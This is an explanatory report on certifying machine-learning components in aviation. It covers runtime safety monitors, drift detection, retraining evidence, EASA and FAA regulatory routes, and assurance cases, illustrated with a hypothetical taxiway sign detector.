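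Developers need many failures to show that a monitor has a high detection rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 failure in 100, they need 299 independent failures, all detected. If the network fails once in 100 uses, collecting these takes about 29,900 uses. Testing the network and monitor together against a limit of 1 undetected failure in 10,000 uses takes almost as many, 29,956 uses without an undetected failure. Making separate claims for the network and the monitor therefore reduces testing only if developers can produce failures more easily, for example by searching for them in a simulator. They then have to show that these failures resemble the ones that occur in service.

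A monitor's false alarm rate matters just as much. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that blocks everything makes any network safe but useless. False alarms can also be dangerous, as when a car brakes for no reason. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes reporting three quantities together: the danger the monitor removes, the danger that remains, and the useful operation lost.

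A correct alarm can still come too late. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop. If the monitor triggers the brakes half a second before the car would collide, the car is 7 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 35 km/h. Terrosi and colleagues therefore counted a crash after a correct alarm as a failure of the monitor. A monitor that runs in the background takes longer to notice an error, according to AVSI, while one that checks every step before the next begins may slow the whole system.

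The backup also has to work safely from any state in which it might take over. Stopping is a reasonable response on an empty taxiway but not on an active runway. A landing system that loses its runway detector at 300 metres can climb away, but it may be unable to do so just above the ground. Engineers need to test handovers from the worst states the monitor permits, accounting for speed, position and how much time the crew has to understand what happened. Several monitors may react to the same event, so AVSI calls for analysis to show that their responses do not interfere harmfully with each other.

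### How well do detectors of unfamiliar inputs work?

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a small network that finds runways in synthetic landing images. An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. Another compared each image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training data. A third checked whether values computed near the network's output lay within the range seen for correct detections. The test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

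In the table, the first two columns give shares of all test images. The last column follows from the published figures.

| Monitors | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

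Together, the monitors halved the number of undetected errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced undetected errors to 12.0 per cent, so the monitors were only slightly better than chance at detecting errors. It was proper to reject some of the images that the network happened to get right, because they were from outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitored system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

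The monitor of image properties did better at detecting severe damage. It rejected every image with the heaviest noise, where the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. Under moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

On familiar kinds of images, a monitor trained to predict failures can work better than standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal values of a network that detects people with those of a separate, general-purpose vision network, and gives a warning when they disagree strongly. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it raised the share of people detected in accepted images from 64.3 to 84.5 per cent. Three standard detectors reached only about 65 per cent.

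The new monitor's advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches, cartoons and scenes in bad weather, where it averaged 34.2 per cent against 32.8 per cent for the best standard detector. Unfamiliar conditions are a main reason for installing a monitor, so results on ordinary test images are not enough.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that many such detectors fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on the network's features rated a randomly chosen dog as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen image from the three known classes only 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The network's training had never required it to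 tell cats from dogs. Similarly, a runway detector trained on images without snow may not have learned any features that would make snow look unusual.

Detectors based on the network's uncertainty have a different weakness, because that uncertainty may be high for a faint but familiar runway and low for something absent from the training data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats high uncertainty as a reason to stop relying on a component, but not low uncertainty as a guarantee of safety.

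Monitors of physical behaviour may perform better than these image results suggest, because many network errors have no effect on the aircraft. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends replaying the same scenarios with and without the monitor and comparing how the whole system behaves. In one experiment it describes, a monitoring system kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have taken it off. This result is more relevant than a detection rate on single images, but it covers only the scenarios tested.

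Researchers are also trying to reduce the loss of availability. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. Its design lets the monitor and the ML component exchange information in both directions and aims to keep the formal safety guarantees. A developer who uses such an exchange has to show that an error in the ML component cannot mislead the monitor through it.

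### What to record in service

Service records can test assumptions that developers could only estimate before approval. For the sign detector, useful records would include the following.

| Assumption | What to record | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A flight encounters two No Entry signs | Signs passed, from the aircraft's position and an airport map | An average of eight |
| Signs are visible from 85 metres | Distance at which each sign first appears clearly | Parked vehicles often hide signs until 60 metres |
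| Pilots react within 3 seconds | Time from alert to braking | Reactions often take 4 seconds |
| Low sun is rare | Time, position and heading at each sign | It affects a tenth of encounters |
| Misses rarely cluster | All twelve network results for each sign | The same signs produce long runs of misses |

A missed sign produces no alert, so the system should not record only alerts. It needs another way to know that a sign was there, such as the airport map, and should save the images whenever the network's output doesn't match the map. People can then check whether the network missed the sign, a truck hid it, or the map was out of date. They should also check a random sample of cases where the two match, since both could be wrong.

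A fleet collects this information quickly. If 100 aircraft each make three flights a day and encounter two signs per flight, the fleet will have 600 encounters a day and 15,000 in 25 days, though many will be with the same signs.

### Detecting drift

Operating conditions can change after a system is approved, for example when airports install brighter lights, cameras age or airlines open new routes. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes drift monitoring as continuously comparing a model's inputs and outputs with a baseline set during training, but finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague.

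Suppose the sign detector normally misses 9 per cent of images, and the share missed varies between encounters with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the encounters are independent, the average over 600 of them has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a rise to 12 per cent would stand out within a day.

A fleet average can hide a local problem. If an airport that accounts for 1 per cent of encounters repaints its signs, the miss rate there might rise from 9 to 60 per cent, but the fleet average would rise by only half a percentage point, which is within the normal daily variation. Developers therefore need separate figures for each airport and important condition, over periods long enough to provide sufficient data.

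Comparing inputs can reveal changes before anyone labels the new images, but it does not show whether the changes matter. It also cannot reveal that the correct answer has changed, for instance if authorities give an existing sign a new meaning. Only comparison with a trustworthy, current reference can reveal that.

Monitors can also become outdated. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists sensor wear and changes in the operating environment among the things that can defeat an argument based on a monitor. A gradual rise in alarms may mean that the network is getting worse or that the monitor's definition of normal is out of date.

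### What retraining invalidates

Agogino and colleagues suggest that developers might replace a frozen model after a set period of use or number of operations. The developers then have to produce much of the evidence again.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment and requirements | Keep, unless service data contradict their assumptions or the permitted use changes |
| Data quality | Audit the new images and labels, and recheck coverage and proportions |
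| Test results | Repeat, preferably on images that influenced neither version |
| Mathematical proofs | Repeat for the new weights |
| Comparison of trained and installed models | Repeat |
| Verification of the monitor's code | Keep if the code and its interfaces are unchanged |
| The monitor's detection rate | Measure again on the new network's failures |
| Service record of the old model | Keep what it shows about airports and crews, but not as evidence of the new model's failure rate |

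The monitor's detection rate is easy to overlook when only the network has changed. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. A monitor that uses the network's internal values may also need new thresholds, since those values can change even when the network's outputs do not.

Developers should also set aside some of the failures from service before retraining begins, so that they can test the new network on them.

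### Learning after taking the risk

Service evidence becomes available only after people have been exposed to the system. If a network's worst failure can kill, it is unacceptable to plan on discovering that failure in service. Defenders of service evidence usually reply that developers can limit exposure by introducing the system in stages.

Developers can begin by running the network on ordinary flights without showing its alerts to the pilots. Missed signs then cause no additional danger, and the developers can still count them. This stage cannot show how pilots react to alerts or, for a network that steers, where the aircraft would have gone under its control.

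The next stage might allow alerts on five aircraft. Suppose the network leaves 2 signs in 1,000 unconfirmed, ten times its limit, and the developers need two weeks to investigate the first miss and withdraw the system. In that time, a fleet of 100 aircraft would miss about 17 more signs, while five aircraft would probably miss none or one. The first miss would come after about 500 encounters on average in either case, so staging mainly reduces the harm done during the investigation.

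It also slows the collection of evidence: five aircraft need 500 days to pass 15,000 signs. This may be an acceptable trade-off for the sign detector because the failure condition is minor.

Service records make up for much less missing evidence when a function's failure would be catastrophic. Five aircraft flying 12 hours a day accumulate about 22,000 hours in a year. A year without failure would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 7,300 hours, while the limit is 1 in a billion. Introducing such a system in stages can expose a serious mistake, but the case for carrying passengers has to rest on evidence that exists before the first flight.

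## How much evidence is enough, and who decides?

Somebody has to decide before the first flight that the evidence is sufficient, and formulas help with only part of that decision. The sign detector needs about 15,000 test encounters without a failure for 95 per cent confidence and more than twice as many for 99.9 per cent, but the safety assessment does not determine which level to use. Other questions, such as how closely a simulator must match a real taxiway, have no formula.

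In their NASA report, Agogino and colleagues identify the kinds of evidence needed but do not say how much of each is sufficient. EASA sets a list of objectives that depends on the risk. The FAA has so far worked out what is sufficient with individual applicants. Many safety researchers think applicants should write out their argument for safety so that an assessor can judge whether the evidence supports it.

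### The W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to its parts, then back up, checking each level against its requirements. EASA adds a second V for machine learning, making the shape a W. The four strokes of the W for the sign detector would be as follows.

1. System engineers give the ML component its requirements and ODD. The developers then specify, collect and label images and train the network.
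2. The developers verify the data and test the trained network against its requirements.
3. Engineers convert the network into an executable model and build it into the aircraft's software or hardware.
4. Engineers verify the executable model, integrate the component and check the whole system against the original requirements.

At the middle peak of the W, the developers have a trained model that has passed verification but does not yet run on the aircraft. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the first V as design and validation, and the second as implementation and verification on the target hardware. If the executable model later misses signs that the trained model found, engineers know the fault arose after the middle peak.

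### Europe's graded objectives

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, sets objectives for each part of this process. For requirements, applicants must define a concept of operations, an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain (ODD) for the ML component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do this, and proposes a method.

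The table lists some of the other objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues, Christensen and colleagues and Stefani and colleagues describe them. The codes stand for data management (DM), learning management (LM) and implementation (IMP).

| Objective | What applicants must do | Possible evidence for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data and verify that the data meet them | A label audit and a measurement of ODD coverage |
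| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and check the model against them on independent data | Recall at airports that supplied no training images |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if they claim credit for it | A record of software versions and processors |
| LM-04 | Quantify how well the model generalises | A miss rate of 9 per cent, correct to within 1.2 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence |
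| LM-06 | Show that changes between training and use do not degrade the model | Miss rates before and after pruning, for each condition |
| LM-10, IMP-11 | Verify the trained model, then the executable one, against the requirements | The same tests on a workstation and on the aircraft's computer |
| LM-16, IMP-12 | Show that this verification is complete | A list of the ODD combinations tested, with reasons for omitting the rest |

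Completeness is among the hardest of these to show. Stefani and colleagues report that EASA wants evidence that the ODD has no safety gaps, and that it suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes and checking data density and model stability in each. The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of ODD parameters.

EASA adjusts the objectives to the application's assurance level, which reflects the severity of a failure, and to the authority given to the AI. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A sign detector that only alerts the crew would belong to Level 1. If the same network triggered the brakes while the crew supervised, it would probably belong to Level 2 and might also need a higher assurance level.

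Aviation has long graded software objectives by the severity of a potential failure. DO-178C has 26 objectives at DAL D, 62 at DAL C and 71 at DAL A. This grading determines how much scrutiny a system receives, but it does not measure how much each extra objective improves safety.

### What a list can miss

An applicant could satisfy many of these objectives with an unsafe network. Suppose the developers measure performance by the share of images missed, and careful tests on thousands of independent images show that the network misses 10 per cent. If the misses cluster on a few signs, the component can still exceed its limit on unconfirmed signs many times over. Because the applicant chooses the performance measure, verification against requirements will expose this only if the applicant has made the limit on whole signs one of the requirements.

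Objective LM-04 has a similar weakness. For a large network, a bound based on the number of possible networks can exceed 100 percentage points, so it is quantified but useless. An assessor would surely reject it, but that decision would rest on the assessor's judgement of what counts as a useful bound.

EASA is aware of the danger. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) advises them to consider the paper's themes, such as assurance and human oversight, together rather than as separate checklists. It also suggests asking applicants how the evidence is linked to the safety assessment, which would reveal the mismatch between missed images and missed signs.

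A list still has practical advantages. Applicants can see what EASA expects before they spend money collecting images, and assessors can notice when a required item is missing. The outcome also depends less on which assessor an applicant gets.

However, limits on criticality can produce odd results. Christensen and colleagues argue that a network combined with a safety net meets LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11 by construction, because they check it at every point of the decision table and store a correction for every error. Even their worst network would qualify, since the stored corrections cover its errors. Yet they write that wrong collision-avoidance advice could cause a catastrophic emergency, and EASA will at first accept no ML component at DAL A or B. A network with exhaustive evidence might therefore be ineligible, while a camera network that misses 1 image in 10 could be eligible because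 its failure is minor.

The restriction is easier to defend as a precaution than as a judgement of each system. The exhaustive check covers only the grid points and assumes that the table is right. If an assessor overlooks a weakness like these, the consequences are far worse in collision avoidance than in a taxiing aid. But the restriction also excludes the simple numerical networks for which proof works best.

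### The proposed European rules

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says the rules would apply the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation and create a framework that other parts of aviation could later use.

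In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal, EASA says it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and ban continuous learning in service for safety-related ones. Developers would retrain models offline and release each new version through a controlled, documented change. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records that investigators can use.

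120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation blog, lists the proposal's exclusions, which include systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI tools that verify other work without independent human checks. If the post is accurate, the proposal may be more permissive than Issue 02, because the list does not include hazardous failure conditions, which normally lead to DAL B.

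Pilots want stricter rules in some respects. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in the same Halldale article, argues that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems are unsuitable on board if nobody can understand or track their processing. Taken literally, the second condition would rule out most neural networks, including one that only points out signs. EASA instead asks for explanations suited to the user. For example, a pilot may need to know that low sun makes the detector unreliable, but would gain little from seeing its weights.

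Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation. This is a large task because EASA's terms of reference list separate regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, ground handling and more.

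### Proposed Issue 03

While the rules were being prepared, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 applications. EASA plans no further concept paper under its current AI roadmap.

The new issue also reorganises the objectives. Christensen and colleagues found that it keeps LM-10 almost word for word as SU-LM-11 and splits LM-04 into two objectives. Under S-LM-06, applicants estimate in advance how well a model should generalise, and under SU-LM-14, they verify afterwards how well it does. For the sign detector, the estimate might be based on the network's complexity and the number of training images, and the verification on a test with new images.

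This separates a weak source of evidence from a much stronger one. But Christensen and colleagues consider theoretical bounds for large networks still too loose to satisfy the first objective. If EASA keeps the objective in this form, it will have to decide whether a good test result can make up for a useless bound.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the document's opening chapters, describes another proposal, called "net safety benefit". A dedicated EASA board could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system's required level could fall below a set minimum.

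There is a reasonable case for accepting less strict evidence for equipment that can prevent accidents. Certification has traditionally focused on what happens when equipment fails, so it doesn't count the accidents that equipment prevents. If stricter evidence requirements delay a useful warning system by five years, crews fly without it during that time.

The reduction would be substantial, though, since moving conventional software from DAL C to DAL D removes 36 of 62 objectives. The applicant would also need to prove the benefit before the system enters service, which requires knowing how often the detector catches signs that pilots would otherwise miss, and how often pilots look less carefully because they trust it. Both are at least as hard to measure as recall. An average benefit could also hide a new kind of accident, for example if crews came to rely on alerts that fail whenever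 the sun is low.

### The unfinished industry standard

Rules of this kind usually refer applicants to an industry standard for the details. For machine learning, that standard is meant to be ED-324 / ARP6983, which a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing since 2019. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, which means they would treat applicants who follow it as having met the rules.

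The first issue of the standard covers models trained on labelled data and frozen before use, on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic services. It leaves out information security and human factors. Applicants still begin with a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a development assurance level (DAL) above C. At DAL C and below, the severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and which documents and data the developers must produce.

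The standard's schedule has slipped. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and left the committee with about 1,800 comments to address. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE is now targeting 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, October 2026) still described the standard as a draft. EUROCAE expects to publish supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning in mid-2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without official examples.

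Both regulators have reservations. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic services, address the component from end to end, and draw on experience from many projects.

The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work rather than on the deployed product. Two teams could follow the same approved training process with equal care, and one network might miss 9 per cent of images while the other misses 14. SAE International and EUROCAE reply, in effect, that their approach is also based on performance, since system-level requirements set thresholds that the model must meet. This answers much of the objection if the thresholds are right and assessors give measured results at least as much weight as completed plans.

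### Approval one project at a time

The FAA has chosen to learn from projects before writing general rules. It normally handles a novel certification question in an issue paper, where the agency and an applicant work out what evidence will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the agency applies this process to ML under its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

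Under the roadmap's seven principles, the FAA will proceed in small steps, using existing methods wherever they are adequate, starting with functions of low criticality, and gaining experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft and drones. It will approve "learned" AI, which no longer changes, before "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. It wants AI to be safe and preferably to improve safety, and it supports industry standards. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must remain with the designers.

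An early case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. The company deliberately chose an advisory function at DAL D. It began with a white paper covering the network, its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

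The case shows that the FAA can approve a neural network without new regulations. It is a less useful precedent for a network that interprets camera images. When a network replaces an existing algorithm, developers can usually run the algorithm to find the correct answer for any input, but nobody has a program that infallibly determines whether an image contains a No Entry sign. The case also provides little guidance on DAL C, where developers must produce much more evidence.

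In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects requirements and evidence.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Share of labelled training images answered correctly |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Tests in daylight, and at night if night is excluded |
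| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | Miss rate on new images |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculation of the output is, in statistical terms | Confidence interval for the miss rate |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Effect of small changes in brightness |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs | Share of ODD combinations with images |

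These are properties of the finished model and its data, so a well-documented process that produced a poor network earns less credit. But the definition of behaviour has a gap. If a detector misses every sign against a low sun within its ODD, the definition still counts its output as intended behaviour. The fault appears only as part of the expected error, where a small average can hide it. An applicant would need separate error limits for important conditions to reveal it.

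The main objection to project-by-project approval is that applicants cannot predict the outcome. A company planning a DAL C sign detector would have to start collecting images before it knew whether the FAA would accept 15,000 encounters or demand 35,000. A second company with a similar product might negotiate a different number. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators publish more detailed papers on common uses, which would turn individual decisions into precedents for others.

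One argument for the FAA's approach is that general rules written too early may be wrong. EASA's objective on theoretical generalisation bounds, for example, sounds reasonable but may be impossible to meet in a useful way for large networks. A regulator that has worked through several real systems should have a better idea of which evidence reveals faults.

### How far the two routes differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "top-down, standards-first" and the American one "bottom-up, applications-first". The approaches do differ in this way, but each regulator also uses the other's method. The FAA intends to rely on industry standards once they exist. EASA already deals with early applicants through project-level documents and special conditions, which add requirements where the ordinary ones do not fit. One such special condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based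 systems*, states that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover explainability or ethics.

A manufacturer's practical concern is having to satisfy both EASA and the FAA. If EASA asks for a record of every training decision and the FAA asks for a confidence interval for the deployed model, the company can supply both from one project, though at a higher cost. If the agencies disagree about whether a test is sufficient, the company may have to repeat the work. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that this duplication could make some uses of ML too expensive to pursue. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the two authorities recognise each other's findings.

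The three writers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from a single approval process. That interest does not weaken the point about cost, but it is a reason to check separately whether a common process would keep the stricter of two requirements or the more convenient one.

### Writing the argument down

An assurance case records why the evidence supports the conclusion, which a list or a negotiation may not do. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes an assurance case as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence, often drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In a GSN diagram, the main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smallest claims. Separate symbols mark the context and the assumptions.

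The same article mentions an older scheme, by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, that also has places to record doubt. Part of a case for the sign detector could look like this in Toulmin's scheme.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The component leaves fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed |
| Grounds | It confirmed the sign in 15,000 test encounters out of 15,000 |
| Warrant | A component exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing so |
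| Backing | The binomial calculation, and records showing that the encounters were independent and the software did not change |
| Qualifier | At 95 per cent confidence, within the ODD |
| Rebuttal | The claim fails if the test contained too few encounters with low sun |

The table shows reviewers the 15,000 successes and also what must be true for those successes to matter, which the test report alone does not show. If all the encounters came from two airports, the backing is weak, and the developers have to collect more varied data or make a more modest claim.

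AMLAS, the method that the developers of the pedestrian-braking program SMIRK used, supplies a template for such a case. Its top claim is that the ML component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in its defined operating context. Developers support the claim in six stages:

- define the scope of the case
- develop and validate the requirements on the model
- manage the data
- train the model
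- verify it
- deploy it in the system

At each stage, the developers fill in an argument pattern with their own evidence, such as a validation record or test results. The patterns make it harder to forget a kind of evidence, but they do not set the number of test images or the confidence level. The developers have to justify those choices in the argument.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The overarching properties offer a shorter starting point. As Tan explains, they are properties of the product awaiting approval, and they emerged from an initiative that the FAA sponsored, though the report presenting them is not official guidance. An applicant may choose any methods and any evidence that convincingly show three things:

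- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is a correct and complete account of what people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation meets that definition in foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The A320's braking logic at Warsaw had correctness, since it did what its designers had defined. But it lacked intent, because that definition overlooked a landing on one main gear leg. For the sign detector, assumptions such as the pilot's 3-second reaction time fall under intent, and most of the tests fall under correctness.

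Innocuity is especially hard to show for a neural network because reviewers cannot trace its weights to requirements, and the weights that recognise signs might also react to a red advertisement on a fuel truck. The developers cannot inspect the unneeded parts one by one, but they can search for such reactions, use a monitor to limit their effects, or prove that certain outputs cannot occur.

Earlier work presents a more complete case for a collision-avoidance controller that combines networks with a safety net. Christensen and colleagues report that it uses GSN and maps the evidence to the objectives of the draft aviation standard. Its central argument is that the decision table is the specification, so exact agreement with the table amounts to exhaustive verification, and the safety net corrects any remaining disagreement.

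This is a strong argument for correctness, at least over the situations the verification covers. It does not show that the table itself is right, so intent needs a separate argument. Setting out the three properties makes that omission easy to see. A list of objectives on generalisation and verification might not reveal it, because the controller can satisfy all of them while reproducing a mistake in the table.

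### When a persuasive argument is wrong

Critics of assurance cases argue that a well-written argument can convince people of something false. The applicant writes the case and has a strong interest in approval. A neat diagram can make weak evidence look organised, and a reviewer may check that every claim has some support without asking whether that support is enough.

SMIRK's final test applied a looser limit on repeated misses than its specification did, and the structure of its safety case did not prevent this. But the developers published the requirements, results and argument together, so an outside reader can compare them and find the mismatch.

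Safety cases are also becoming easier to write. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* cites work in which researchers prompted GPT-4, an early large language model, to produce them in valid GSN. Correct notation therefore no longer shows that somebody has thought hard about the system. Using a second model as a reviewer helps less than one might hope, because both models may accept the same bad step. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different providers.

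Human reviewers have their own biases. Tan also cites evidence that explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. A fluent safety case may sway an assessor similarly. One safeguard is to have somebody other than the author write the rebuttals, with access to the raw data and freedom to run further tests. For the sign detector, this reviewer might ask for every missed image and look for a common cause.

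A list of objectives limits this danger because it makes some evidence compulsory, however well the argument is written. An applicant cannot explain away a missing label audit if an objective requires one. But applicants can complete every required item without anyone asking whether the items together support the safety claim, and an explicit argument makes that less likely. The two work well together, with the objectives setting the minimum and the argument showing why the evidence is sufficient for the particular function.

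### Later answers on sufficiency

Work since the NASA report has produced partial answers. The simplest applies to functions whose correct outputs are listed in a finite table. Developers can check every entry, as Christensen and colleagues did, so they don't need a confidence level for agreement with the table itself.

Other researchers reduce what the evidence must show. Tan describes a 2025 proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby that when developers can assure a component only weakly, the system's architecture should compensate, for instance with a strongly assured guard that checks the component's outputs. The question then becomes how much evidence the guard needs, rather than how much the network needs. Like other monitors, a guard helps most where a conventional program can check the network's answer.

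EASA asks for evidence proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It applies the same principle to AI tools used in development. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the developers should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk. This is sensible guidance on where to concentrate effort, but it sets no threshold, so two assessors who accept it could still disagree about whether 15,000 encounters are enough.

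Tan's own contribution concerns engineering work done with AI rather than ML components on aircraft, but one of its rules would transfer well to those components. Before each piece of work, engineers state what evidence acceptance requires and what happens if the evidence falls short. Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, divided into 17 units of work. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses were also favourable, but the engineers had required proof that the results would stay stable when they divided the part into smaller pieces for the calculation. The proof was insufficient, so the stresses went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically.

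The trial is a single case run by its author, Tan, who does not claim that it demonstrates structural safety. It still shows how to prevent a good result from being accepted in place of missing evidence. The sign detector's developers could decide before testing that they need 15,000 encounters from at least 40 airports, with no failures and separate results for low sun. If they reached 15,000 at only 12 airports, the result would not pass, however good the recall. They would have to visit more airports, restrict the system to the kinds of airport they had tested, or ask the authority to accept the shortfall openly.

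Even when the criteria are fixed in advance, the regulator still has to agree that 40 airports is the right number, which requires staff who can judge sampling plans and network tests as well as conventional software. One question that EASA's paper for other authorities suggests they consider is what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need themselves, and what they should send for independent assessment. An authority that cannot examine the data will depend on the applicant's account of them, whichever route it has chosen.

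Regulators could remove some of the arbitrariness by publishing defaults, such as a confidence level for each DAL and a rule for counting correlated trials. Applicants could still propose alternatives if they gave reasons. These defaults would be conventions, much like the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They would at least let developers calculate the cost of a test before starting it and let the public see how much doubt the regulator had agreed to accept.
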